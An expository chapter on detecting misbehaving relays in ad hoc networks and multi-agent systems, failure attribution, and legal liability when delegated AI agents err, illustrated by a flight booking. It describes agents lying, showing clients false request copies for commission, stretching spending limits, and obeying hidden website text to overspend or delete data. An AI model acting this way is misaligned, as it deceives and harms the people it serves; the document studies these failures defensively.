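Marti, Giuli and colleagues (2000), in *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, proposed the watchdog. It relies on the fact that nearby devices can overhear a radio transmission meant for someone else. Suppose handset A gives handset B a packet to forward to handset C. A is too far from C to reach it directly, but it can usually hear B transmit. The watchdog on A works as follows:

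1. A keeps a copy of each packet that it gives to B.
2. A listens to B's transmissions and compares them with the copies. When one matches, A deletes the copy.
3. If a copy remains after a set time, A adds one to its count of B's failures.
4. If the count passes a threshold, A reports B to the node that originally sent the packets.

A can also detect changes to the packet, unless the network encrypts each radio link separately. But A has to know where B should send the packet next, or B could avoid detection by transmitting to a node that doesn't exist. The watchdog therefore works best with *source routing*, where each packet carries the full list of nodes on its route.

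A second component, the *pathrater*, uses the watchdogs' reports to choose routes. Each node gives every other node it knows a rating, starting at 0.5. The rating rises by 0.01 every 200 milliseconds while the other node is on a route in use, up to 0.8, and falls by 0.05 when a link to it breaks. A node that a watchdog has reported gets a rating of −100. The pathrater averages the ratings along each route and picks the route with the highest average. A route with three nodes rated 0.8 and one suspect averages −24.4, so the pathrater will choose any route without a suspect over it. If every known route contains a suspect, the sender can request new ones.

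Marti and colleagues simulated a network of 50 nodes moving at up to 20 metres per second in a square 670 metres wide. The network carried ten data streams for 200 seconds, and up to 40% of the nodes agreed to carry packets and then dropped all of them. Without any defence, average throughput (the share of packets that arrived) fell by 16% when 10% of the nodes misbehaved and by 32% when 40% did. The table gives the effect of the two components, including requests for new routes, when 40% of the nodes misbehaved. Overhead is the ratio of routing transmissions to data transmissions.

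| | Nodes pause for 60 seconds between movements | Nodes move constantly |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in throughput | 17% | 27% |
| Overhead without the components | 9% | 12% |
| Overhead with them | 17% | 24% |

Average throughput stayed above 80% in both cases. Requests for new routes caused most of the extra overhead. The pathrater achieved little by itself because it relied on the watchdog to identify which nodes were dropping packets.

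The watchdogs also reported many innocent nodes. When every node behaved properly and moved constantly, the watchdogs made an average of 111 false reports per simulation, in just over three minutes of simulated time. This hardly affected throughput, because a wrongly reported node had often moved out of range or was in an area with many colliding transmissions, so the sender lost little by avoiding it. The reports were good enough for choosing the next relay, but they would be far too unreliable for assigning blame or demanding a refund.

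### Where overhearing fails

Marti and colleagues listed six situations in which a watchdog may miss misbehaviour or report the wrong node. All six have rough counterparts among agents.

| Situation | In the radio network | Among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous collision | Another transmission drowns out B's, so A can't tell whether B forwarded the packet | A log entry is missing, so nobody can tell whether a handover took place |
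| Receiver collision | A hears B forward the packet, but a collision stops C from receiving it | The agency's agent sends the request, but the airline's agent never processes it |
| Limited transmission power | B transmits strongly enough for A to hear but too weakly for C | An agent shows its client one request and sends its supplier another |
| False report | A reports B for dropping packets that B forwarded | An agent blames its supplier for its own mistake |
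| Collusion | B forwards the packet to C and doesn't report that C dropped it | An agency covers up a mistake by a supplier it owns |
| Partial dropping | B drops packets slightly too rarely to reach the threshold | An agent ignores customers' conditions only now and then |

Some of these problems are more serious for agents. Marti and colleagues expected few nodes to manipulate their transmission power, because doing so wastes battery and doesn't benefit a selfish node. An agent needs almost no resources to show its client a false copy of a request, and its operator may earn a higher commission if it does.

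The network also has a partial defence against false reports. If A claims that B is dropping everything, the sender may notice that the destination's acknowledgements still arrive. If A suppresses the acknowledgements to hide this, B can detect that and report A. A traveller would have a similar check if the airline sent them a confirmation directly, with a copy of the request it received. Marti and colleagues' only suggestion for dealing with collusion was that a network might have to forbid two untrusted nodes in a row.

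The watchdog can't work unmodified for agents, because they normally communicate over encrypted connections to one recipient at a time. The traveller's agent can't see what the agency's agent tells the airline, so it needs a copy from either the agency's agent or the airline, and has to consider whether the copy is genuine.

### Refusing service to bad relays

Under the pathrater, a node that drops packets no longer has to carry any for other nodes, but they still deliver its own. A selfish owner would therefore benefit from being reported. Two groups of researchers raised this objection and proposed that nodes also refuse to forward packets for any node that misbehaves.

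Buchegger and Le Boudec (2002) describe one such system in *Performance Analysis of the CONFIDANT Protocol*. They took the idea from Richard Dawkins's example of birds that pick parasites off one another's heads. Birds that help everyone lose out to cheats that never return the favour. But "grudgers", which stop helping a bird once it has cheated them, eventually outnumber the cheats. CONFIDANT speeds up this process by letting nodes learn from what happens to others:

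1. Each node monitors its neighbours, much as a watchdog does.
2. If a neighbour misbehaves more often than chance would explain, the node lowers that neighbour's rating. Its own experience counts most, what it sees happen to others counts less, and reports count least.
3. The node sends an alarm to a list of "friends". A friend acts on an alarm from a source it fully trusts, or on several from partly trusted sources whose trust adds up to the same amount.
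4. When a rating falls too low, the node deletes all routes through the offender and can ignore the offender's own requests.

In simulations of a busy 50-node network with 15 malicious nodes, those nodes dropped around 70% of packets when there was no defence and less than 3% with CONFIDANT. The share of packets that arrived stayed fairly stable until more than 60% of the nodes were malicious. But the conditions were favourable, because every honest node reported to the sender and the only misbehaviour was dropping packets. The simulations therefore didn't measure the harm that false alarms could do. The protocol also assumes that no node can shed a bad reputation by posing as another.

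Michiardi and Molva (2001) were more worried about false alarms, so nodes in their system, *CORE*, share only good ratings. A node rates each observation of a neighbour between −1 and +1 and takes a weighted average. When a request succeeds, the reply lists the nodes that helped, and their reputations rise. Bad ratings come only from a node's own observations, so a malicious node can't ruin another's reputation by spreading lies. If a node's overall reputation becomes negative, others refuse its requests. Good reputations fade with time, so a node can't cooperate briefly and then stay idle except when it needs something.

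When nodes share only praise, victims can't warn others. In one of Michiardi and Molva's examples, three neighbours discover that a node is misbehaving, but the rest of the network doesn't find out. Michiardi and Molva also assume that misbehaving nodes don't collude, but a party with many fake identities could use them to praise one another. They described the design without simulating it. *Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad Hoc Networks* avoids both false praise and false blame by using only direct observations, but each node has to discover every bad neighbour for itself.

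Agents' operators would face the same choices. A travel agency's customers may each deal with it once a year, so they would learn about its agent slowly unless they shared reports. But sharing reports would let a competitor submit large numbers of invented complaints. A sensible compromise would be to accept only complaints that come with evidence of the transaction, such as a handover record that both parties signed. A complaint could still be unfair, but it would have to come from a real customer.

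CORE also gives older observations more weight than recent ones, so that a few broken radio links don't ruin a good record. This is riskier with agents, because a system that favours old evidence would be slow to detect a decline after an operator replaces the underlying model.

### Replaying what a node did

Reputation systems typically need a node to misbehave repeatedly, and a group of dishonest nodes can turn one against an innocent party. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, wanted proof of a single fault that would never implicate a correct node. Their system doesn't depend on overhearing, so it also works over the internet. It makes every node keep a log that others can check:

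1. A node logs each message it sends or receives. Each entry includes a hash that depends on all earlier entries.
2. The sender attaches a signed hash of its log to every message, and the recipient returns one with the acknowledgement. Neither can later deny the exchange or rewrite its history without leaving evidence.
3. Several other nodes serve as a node's *witnesses*. They collect the signed hashes it has given out and check that all of them fit one log.
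4. Each witness runs a copy of the program that the node should be using, feeds it the messages from the log, and compares the results with what the node actually sent.
5. If the results differ, the witness has proof that any other node can check. If a node doesn't answer a witness's questions, other nodes treat it as suspect until it does.

Checking for a single log catches faults that no victim could detect alone. In one example, a server with 10 units of storage to lend grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each client sees a correct answer, but the two answers together show that the server has promised 13 units. If the server kept a separate log for each client to hide this, the signed hashes would conflict. A booking agent that sold the last seat on a flight to two travellers could be caught in a similar way.

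The number of witnesses determines both the cost and the strength of the guarantee. To be certain of detecting faults, every faulty node needs at least one honest witness. If up to a tenth of 1,000 nodes may be faulty, each needs 100 witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues show that far fewer are enough if the network accepts a small probability *P* that some node has only faulty witnesses. With *N* nodes, of which a fraction φ may be faulty, the number needed is

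ψ = ln(1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*N*</sup>) / ln φ, rounded up.

For *N* = 1,000, φ = 0.1 and *P* = 0.001, this gives six witnesses instead of 100.

The researchers tested PeerReview on a file server, a video-streaming network and an email system. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request on the file server. With two witnesses per server, each machine also had to repeat the work of two others, and its capacity fell to about a third. Five witnesses raised an email node's average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Machines can delay some of this work until quiet periods.

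PeerReview finds a fault only after it has affected an honest node. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore say that it isn't enough by itself when a fault does irreversible damage, such as making a cash machine pay out money. PeerReview also requires identities that a faulty node can't easily replace, and it can't check information from outside the system. If a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, its log will be consistent with the false report.

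Most importantly for agents, PeerReview defines a fault as a departure from the program that the node is supposed to run. It therefore can't detect a node that follows the program but defeats its purpose. For example, if a storage network's program lets members contribute nothing, PeerReview can't expose those that contribute nothing.

### A watchdog that judges answers

Li and colleagues, whose system treats agents as hosts in an ad hoc network, adapted the watchdog so that it doesn't have to overhear anything. When one agent passes work to another, the first agent's watchdog, a language model, checks the second agent's result for problems such as factual errors and misuse of tools. It records 1 if it finds misbehaviour and 0 if the result seems useful and consistent with the information the first agent has.

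Each agent keeps two counts for every other agent, *x* for bad observations and *y* for good ones. Both start at 1, which represents having no evidence either way. After an observation *s*, the counts change to

*x* ← λ*x* + *s* and *y* ← λ*y* + (1 − *s*).

The discount λ is 0.9, so each new observation reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth. The estimated probability of misbehaviour is *x*/(*x* + *y*). The method is called Bayesian because the two counts describe a probability distribution over how unreliable the other agent is, which each observation updates. Three bad observations in a row have this effect:

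| Bad observations | *x* | *y* | Estimated misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3.439 | 0.729 | 0.83 |

An agent stops sending work to any other agent whose estimate is 0.7 or higher, so two bad observations are enough to exclude an agent. If the excluded agent returns under a new name, its counts reset to 1 and 1 and its estimate to 0.50, so it can receive work again. The mechanism therefore does not protect against whitewashing unless something else links the new name to the old one.

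An agent can also stay below the threshold without changing its name. Suppose it misbehaves in every other task, starting with the first, and the watchdog catches it each time. On that evidence alone, its estimate peaks at 0.68 after the first offence and later settles between about 0.47 and 0.53, so the other agent would keep sending it work indefinitely. This is the same weakness as partial dropping in the radio network. A lower threshold would help, but a newcomer starts at 0.50, so any threshold at or below that would exclude every newcomer.

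Agents can also ask others for their counts. An agent compares each report with its own current estimate, allowing for the uncertainty in both, and normally ignores a report that differs too much unless it already trusts the witness. It gives accepted reports less weight than its own observations.

To test the system, Li and colleagues gave groups of agents 153 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and told some of the agents to lie. The figures are the percentage of questions each group answered correctly.

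| Truthful agents | Lying agents | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3 | 84.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6 | 86.3 |

Reputation raised accuracy from 33.3% to 83.0% when three of the five agents were liars. The best rival system in that test scored 32.0%. This suggests that agents can isolate a misbehaving majority without a central controller, at least when the misbehaviour is easy to recognise. In a sample run on a mathematics problem, a liar gave cars in "standstill traffic" a speed above zero. Another agent had correctly used zero, and the watchdog rejected the liar's answer.

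Finding the responsible agent in a delegation chain would be much harder than in this test. The liars had instructions to lie, whereas a relay seeking a higher commission could be truthful almost all the time. The questions had correct answers that the watchdog might know, but whether an €800 ticket is "cheap" depends on the traveller. The watchdog also ran on the same language model as the agents in its group, so it may have missed the same things they did. Agents didn't change names in the test, which also didn't separately measure the effect of false reports about other agents.

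Li and colleagues acknowledge a "cold start" problem, because the group is vulnerable until the watchdogs have seen enough to judge the other agents. That may never happen if the traveller books one flight and doesn't use the agency again. Li and colleagues suggest carrying reputations over between sessions, or giving agents in riskier roles a worse starting reputation. The first would require agents to have identities that last longer than a session.

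The watchdog may also blame the wrong party, because it judges the returned result, not how the work was done. If the agency's agent passes on a false fare from its supplier, the traveller's agent lowers its rating of the agency's agent. The lower rating may be reasonable when choosing whom to hire next, because the agency chose the supplier, but it doesn't show where the error began.

### When changing the task is part of the job

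A watchdog has to check whether the task an agent sent means the same thing as the task it received. A difference in wording isn't evidence of a fault, because agents are supposed to rewrite tasks.

A program can check this for conditions in a fixed format. If the agency's agent received a request with a €300 limit and sent one without it, the agent dropped the limit. This comparison is as clear as the one between packets, provided both copies are genuine. Ordinary language is harder to check. A program that searched for the word "approval" would have found nothing wrong with the note in Sun and colleagues' experiment that called a missing approval a formality. Detecting such a change takes a person or a language model, and either can make mistakes.

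PeerReview's approach is to run the agent again, but this is difficult with a language model. The model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Li and colleagues set it to 0.7 to encourage variety among their agents. A second run may therefore book a different flight, even though nobody tampered with the first. For ordinary programs, Haeberlen and colleagues solve this by logging the "seed" used to generate random numbers, so that a witness can reproduce them. An operator could log a model's seed too, but the witness would also need the same version of the model and the same software. Even then, small differences in how computers round numbers can change a word, which can change the rest of the answer.

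Even a perfect replay would detect only some faults. Suppose the agency's model tends to read "cheap flight" as "cheap for business class". A witness that runs the same model on the same request gets the same booking, so PeerReview finds no fault. This is useful evidence against fraud, because it shows that the agency didn't swap the model or invent the output. But the traveller's complaint is that the agency used a model that misreads requests, and the replay can't detect that because the witness's copy makes the same mistake.

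PeerReview would be more practical if a witness replayed only the ordinary software around the model, which can behave identically every time. The log would record the model's answers as outside input, like the weather station's readings. The replay would show whether the software enforced the spending limit, sent the request that the model wrote, and asked for approval when it should have. A person or another model would then have to judge only the model's own decisions.

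Investigators could also learn from runs that don't match. Suppose they give the agency's agent the original request 100 times, with the fares available that day. If it chooses business class twice, the booking was probably a rare slip, or something unusual influenced the agent. If it chooses business class 60 times, either the agent has a systematic flaw or the request was ambiguous. They could then add "under €300" and repeat the test. If the business-class bookings disappear, the traveller's agent may share the blame for leaving out a limit it had been given. Such a test shows what the agent tends to do, but can't prove why it made a particular booking.

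Replays also take a lot of computation, because every witness has to run the model again. Two witnesses checking everything would triple the computation. PeerReview allows witnesses to wait until they notice a problem before they check a log. Similarly, an agent system could keep full logs of every booking but replay only the bookings that a customer disputes.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

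Investigating a failed task may require reading a log with dozens of steps by several agents. Researchers are developing programs to automate this work, called *failure attribution*, by identifying the agent and the step at fault from the log.

Much of this work uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 logs of failed tasks, 126 from agent teams assembled by a program and 58 from a hand-built system. Human experts worked over several rounds to agree on which agent and step were at fault in each log. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the agents ran on GPT-4o. That model is now old, so current agents may fail in other ways.

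The step to find is the *decisive error*, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. The original study of Who&When tried three ways of asking a language model to find it:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step.
- **Step by step:** the model goes through the log in order and judges each step, until it finds the error.
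- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on.

Finding the step that went wrong in a 64-step log takes one question to the model if it reads the whole log at once, six with binary search, and up to 64 if it goes step by step. If the model picks the wrong half at the start of a binary search, it can no longer find the right step.

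Later methods rely on more than a well-worded question. AgenTracer is a small language model trained on about 2,500 logs of failed runs with the faulty step marked. Other methods, such as *DeFA* (2026), use the dependencies between steps.

Researchers report two main scores. *Agent accuracy* is the share of logs in which the program identifies the right agent, and *step accuracy* is the share in which it identifies the right step. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent usually takes many steps. In a log of 30 steps divided equally among three agents, a random guess finds the right agent a third of the time and the right step one time in 30. An engineer fixing the software needs to know the step, but a traveller seeking a refund may need to know only the agent, if each agent belongs to a different company.

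Some studies also give credit for near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) accepts an answer within a fixed number of steps of the right one, and *DeFA* reports results for margins of one and three steps. A near miss is useful to an engineer, who will read the surrounding steps anyway. But in a delegation chain, the next step may belong to another company. If the agency's agent made the error in step 7 and the program names step 8, where the airline's agent accepted the request, the traveller would complain to the wrong company. Agent accuracy is the safer measure here because it gives credit only for naming the right agent.

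A program's score is only as meaningful as the labels that researchers compare it with. *ReCast* (2026) describes how researchers built a larger collection, Who&When Pro, by starting with successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, with 18 types of error. The cause of each failure is known without asking experts, because the same task had succeeded without the inserted error.

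The method has a drawback for assigning blame because it inserts a single cause for each failure, while real failures may have several. Suppose the agency's agent drops the price limit and the airline's agent would have ignored the limit anyway. Correcting either error alone wouldn't have prevented the wrong booking, so testing one correction at a time would identify neither. Inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) removes descriptive data that would reveal where the error is. It also withholds the correct answer to the task, which is more realistic, since an investigator may not know the right outcome.

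*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether there is always one right label. It includes a smaller collection of 289 cases in which experts could mark the log from more than one perspective. In the flight example, one expert might reasonably choose the step in which the traveller's agent wrote a vague request, and another the step in which the agency's agent failed to ask what "cheap" meant. A program that has to pick one step will look more certain than the evidence allows. How much blame each party deserves is also partly a legal question.

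The methods' published scores are hard to compare because studies use different sets of logs, allow different margins of error, and differ in whether they reveal the correct answer. Anyone who wanted to use one of these methods for disputes between companies would have to test it on logs from similar disputes.

Those logs might also be incomplete, whereas the standard form of the task gives the program a full transcript of what every agent wrote. In a dispute between a traveller, an agency and an airline, each party keeps its own records and has a reason to leave some out. If the agency's log lists the traveller's agent as the source of the vague request, a program that relies on the log will blame that agent, whether or not the entry is true. If both sides signed each handover, there would be a reliable record of what passed between the companies. The program could compare those signed messages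 first and use each company's internal log only for what happened between handovers.

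## Who answers for the outcome

An investigator who finds the step where a price limit disappeared still has to establish who owes the traveller money. "Who is responsible?" can mean who authorised the action, who caused it, who was at fault or who must pay, and the answers can differ. Suppose the traveller in the flight example set a limit of €300. The agency's agent left the limit out of its request, and the airline's agent sold an €800 business-class ticket that matched the request, so the traveller paid €500 more than the limit.

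| Question | Answer in the flight example |
|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | The traveller authorised a ticket for up to €300, but nobody entitled to spend the traveller's money authorised one for €800 |
| Who caused it? | The traveller and all three agents, since there would be no ticket without any one of them |
| Who was at fault? | The agency, if a competent operator would have prevented or noticed the omission |
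| Who must pay? | Whoever contracts and law make liable, and otherwise the traveller |

These questions need different evidence. A delegation token can show what the traveller authorised, but to identify causes, an investigator has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Fault requires a standard of conduct as well as a record, and Nian and colleagues point out that a standard can be impossible to apply if the record lacks the relevant information. If a person must approve any booking over €300 but the agency's log has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether the agency broke the rule, however many other events it contains. Payment may not depend on any of this, since an insurer can owe the traveller €500 without having authorised, caused or mishandled anything.

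### Degrees of responsibility

The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test breaks down when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so no vote would count as a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead ask how many other votes would have to change before this one mattered. They define a party's *degree of responsibility* as

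1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this party. The other changes must not prevent the outcome by themselves, and a party that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five voters would have to switch before the result hung on one of the remaining six, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters is already decisive and scores 1.

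Every hop in the flight example was necessary. There would be no €800 ticket if the traveller's agent had not delegated the task, if the agency's agent had kept the limit, or if the airline's agent had declined the sale. Each agent therefore has a *k* of 0 and a score of 1. The traveller also scores 1 for making the request.

Now suppose the agency runs two programs that check bookings, and a booking goes ahead if either approves it. Both overlook the missing limit. The booking would depend on the first checker only if the second had rejected it, so *k* is 1 and each checker scores 1/2. If the agency requires both approvals, either checker could have stopped the booking alone, so each scores 1 for the same mistake.

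Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this sensitivity to the causal model an advantage because it focuses the argument on which model best describes the world. In his example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. The formula gives each a score of 1/2 if either could have started the fire alone, but 1 if the wood was so wet that both were needed.

It may be hard to settle on a model for agents. Suppose the airline's agent has a flaw that would have made it ignore a price limit even if it had received one. In a simple model, the agency's omission and the airline's flaw were each enough to cause the wrong booking, so each scores 1/2. A more detailed model includes the fact that the airline's agent never received a limit, so the flaw played no part and scores 0. The parties need to agree on how the agents interacted to choose between the models,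 and they may have to run the airline's agent on a request it never received to find the flaw at all.

Degree of responsibility also assumes that all the facts are known. For a party that acts under uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the party believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

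Suppose the agency believed that its agent dropped price limits in 1% of bookings, and that a dropped limit always led to a wrong ticket for which the agent's degree of responsibility would be 1. The agency's degree of blame for using the agent is then 0.01. If ordinary testing would have revealed a rate of 20%, its degree of blame based on what it should have known is 0.2. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what a party should have known than about what it knew. Neither figure measures how badly the agency behaved, because the calculation leaves out how easily it could have fixed the problem.

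### Why the scores are not shares of a loss

The traveller and the three agents each score 1. If each party paid its score times the loss, they would pay €2,000 in total for a €500 loss. Dividing each score by the total reduces each party's share to €125. But the traveller would still lose €125 for asking for a cheap flight, and the airline would pay as much as the agency that dropped the limit. Fake hops would also reduce every real party's share.

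Payment by score could reward weak safeguards. If the agency's only checker misses the error, it scores 1. If the agency adds a second checker and lets either one approve a booking, the first checker's score for the same mistake falls to 1/2, although errors can now get through more easily.

Chockler and Halpern don't propose their scores as a payment rule. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might be a better name, and they note that in American law one wrongdoer's liability doesn't necessarily shrink because another also caused the injury. They also mention work on a version based on the *Shapley value*, which game theorists use to divide a total among participants. Each participant's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. These shares always add up to the whole, so four necessary parties would get a quarter each. In the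 flight example, an equal split would again cost the traveller €125, because the Shapley value measures contribution and ignores fault.

### Four positions on who should pay

The simplest rule is that the origin always pays. The traveller chose to use an agent and benefits from it, and the rule gives people a reason to choose agents carefully. JPMorgan Chase took this position in October 2026, when it warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) adds that the bank is blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because of security risks.

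But a traveller can't supervise a fare supplier three hops away, and Tomašev and colleagues doubt it is reasonable to expect this. They warn against creating a *moral crumple zone*, in which a person has no meaningful control over an outcome and is in the chain only to absorb liability. If whoever started the chain is always liable, operators also have less reason to improve their agents.

A second position is that the operator of the faulty agent should pay. This puts the cost on the party best able to prevent a repeat, and it probably matches most people's sense of fairness. Its weakness is that the traveller has to show which agent failed, using logs that belong to the companies involved, and that the failure amounted to a fault.

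Alternatively, everyone in the chain could be liable *jointly and severally*, so the traveller can claim the full €500 from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. The traveller doesn't have to find out which agent was at fault, or bear the risk that its operator has no money. But a careful airline may end up paying for the mistakes of an agency it didn't choose, so it has a reason to refuse business from agents it doesn't know.

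Tomašev and colleagues start from ordinary contracts. The traveller holds the agency liable under their agreement, the agency seeks recourse from its supplier under theirs, and nobody can escape by blaming a subcontractor. In a long chain, they worry, the distance between the original request and the final action may still leave nobody accountable. They therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, which are points fixed in advance by contract where an agent must do one of two things:

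- take on full liability for everything that happens downstream, which in effect insures the user against failures by later agents, or
- stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

Since an agent has no money, its operator would have to accept liability. The traveller's claim would then go no further than that operator, whatever happened later in the chain. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, which would include buying a non-cancellable ticket.

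### Three hard cases

The rules differ most clearly when the fault is hard to locate or the party at fault can't pay. In the first case below, the agency's agent obeys hidden text on a fare website and buys the most expensive ticket. In the second, every agent stretches the traveller's limit slightly. In the third, the agency's agent omits the limit and the agency is insolvent. The table shows who bears the loss.

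| Rule | Hidden text on a website | Limit stretched at each hop | Insolvent agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The origin pays | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |
| The operator of the faulty agent pays | Agency, if its defences were inadequate | Traveller, if no single stretch counts as a fault | Traveller |
| All operators are jointly liable | Whichever operator the traveller claims from | Whichever operator the traveller claims from | The other operators |
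| Firebreak at the agency | Agency | Agency, for what happened from its own hop onward | Traveller, unless the agency has insurance or a deposit |

**The misled relay.** The website's owner deserves the blame but may be impossible to find. Under a fault-based rule, who bears the loss then depends on how well a competent operator could have defended its agent. If no known defence would have stopped the attack, the agency wasn't at fault and the traveller bears the loss. Under a firebreak, the agency pays whether or not it was at fault, and can pursue the website's owner itself. The agency also chose which websites its agent would read, so it can reduce the risk more easily than the traveller can.

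Suppose the chain has four agents, including one that belongs to a fare supplier, and each treats the limit it receives as approximate and adds 10%. The traveller's €300 limit becomes €330, €363, €399 and then €439, and the airline's agent sells a ticket for €430. None of the agents made a large error, but the traveller has paid €130 too much. Each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1, because if any one of them had not added its 10%, the final limit would have been €399 and the ticket would have exceeded it. For a €320 ticket, each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/4, because one 10% increase would have been enough to allow the purchase.

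Each 10% stretch may fall within what Tomašev and colleagues call an agent's *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions it carries out without question. A firebreak at the agency would recover €100 of the €130, because the agency's agent had received a limit of €330. The traveller's own agent, upstream of the firebreak, added the other €30. Attenuation would prevent agents from stretching a limit that a program can check, but the meaning of a condition such as "somewhere quiet" could still drift.

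The agency could instead ask the traveller to approve each change. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests start approving them without looking. The traveller would then appear to have authorised the €430 ticket. An operator could therefore ask for approval so often that the origin ends up paying despite the firebreak.

**The insolvent operator.** Joint liability works best when one operator can't pay, because the others are still liable. A firebreak can make matters worse by concentrating the liability in one company. A company with few assets might accept firebreaks for a fee and close after the first large claim. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever accepts a task should place a bond in escrow beforehand. The delegator can dispute the result within a set period by posting a matching bond. If automatic resolution fails, a panel of human experts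 or AI agents decides. A bond would make a firebreak much more reliable, although a traveller who has just overpaid by €500 may be unable to afford the matching bond.

For everyday purchases, a firebreak at the company the user dealt with seems the best of the four rules, provided the company has insurance or a deposit. The traveller would only have to show what they asked for and what they got.

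### What existing law provides

Under old common-law rules, an agent generally needs the principal's permission to appoint a sub-agent, and normally answers to the principal for what the sub-agent does. These rules apply to people and companies, and software can't owe anyone a duty. A court would therefore probably treat the AI agents as the means by which the companies acted, and ask whether the agency had promised to make the booking itself or only to find someone who could.

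The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* addresses unintended harm. The taskforce is industry-led, and courts don't have to follow its statement. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded in July 2026 that existing law can mostly deal with harm from AI without a special regime. An injured party can rely on established grounds such as contract, negligence, product liability and misrepresentation.

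It concludes that a business can't avoid responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm downstream, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports. The agency therefore couldn't defend itself just by saying that its agent made the mistake, and the traveller would have difficulty claiming from the company that trained the model. The final version also expands on *non-delegable duties*, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). A party with such a duty stays liable even if it hands the work to a competent contractor. The duty has much the same effect as a firebreak, except that the law imposes it and the party can't choose to stop and ask instead.

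The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A company can count as the manufacturer merely by putting its name on the product, so a travel agency that sells another firm's agent as "TravelBot" could be liable as if it had built the agent.

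The Directive wouldn't cover the business-class ticket. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Financial losses count only if they result from such damage. The traveller would have to claim under contract or other national law, which the Directive leaves in place.

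Hidden text on a fare website might lead a traveller's agent to delete the traveller's family photos. The agent's maker would be liable if the agent was defective, and a court could take cybersecurity requirements into account when deciding whether it was. The website owner's part in the deletion wouldn't reduce the maker's liability to the traveller, and the maker couldn't exclude that liability in its terms of use. If several companies were liable, the traveller could claim the full amount from any of them.

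This joint liability applies to the companies that supply a defective product, not to every operator in a delegation chain. An agent's manufacturer is also liable for a defective component if the manufacturer authorised or consented to its connection with the agent. It is unclear whether this covers another company's agent that the first agent finds on an open network. A distributor becomes liable if the traveller can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. This is similar to treating a relay as the origin when it hides its source.

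The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and if the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The duty covers only records that the company has, so it doesn't directly penalise a company for keeping no logs. But a court must also presume a defect if the agent's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states can choose to compensate victims from a special scheme.

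The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility across the companies that build and supply an AI system. In October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, a claim for a badly booked flight depends mainly on national contract law.

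### Diffused responsibility in teams of agents

Liability rules can also affect how carefully companies check for mistakes, since a company that expects to pay for them has a reason to look. When people share responsibility, they often leave the checking to someone else, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents do the same.

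In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test data had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

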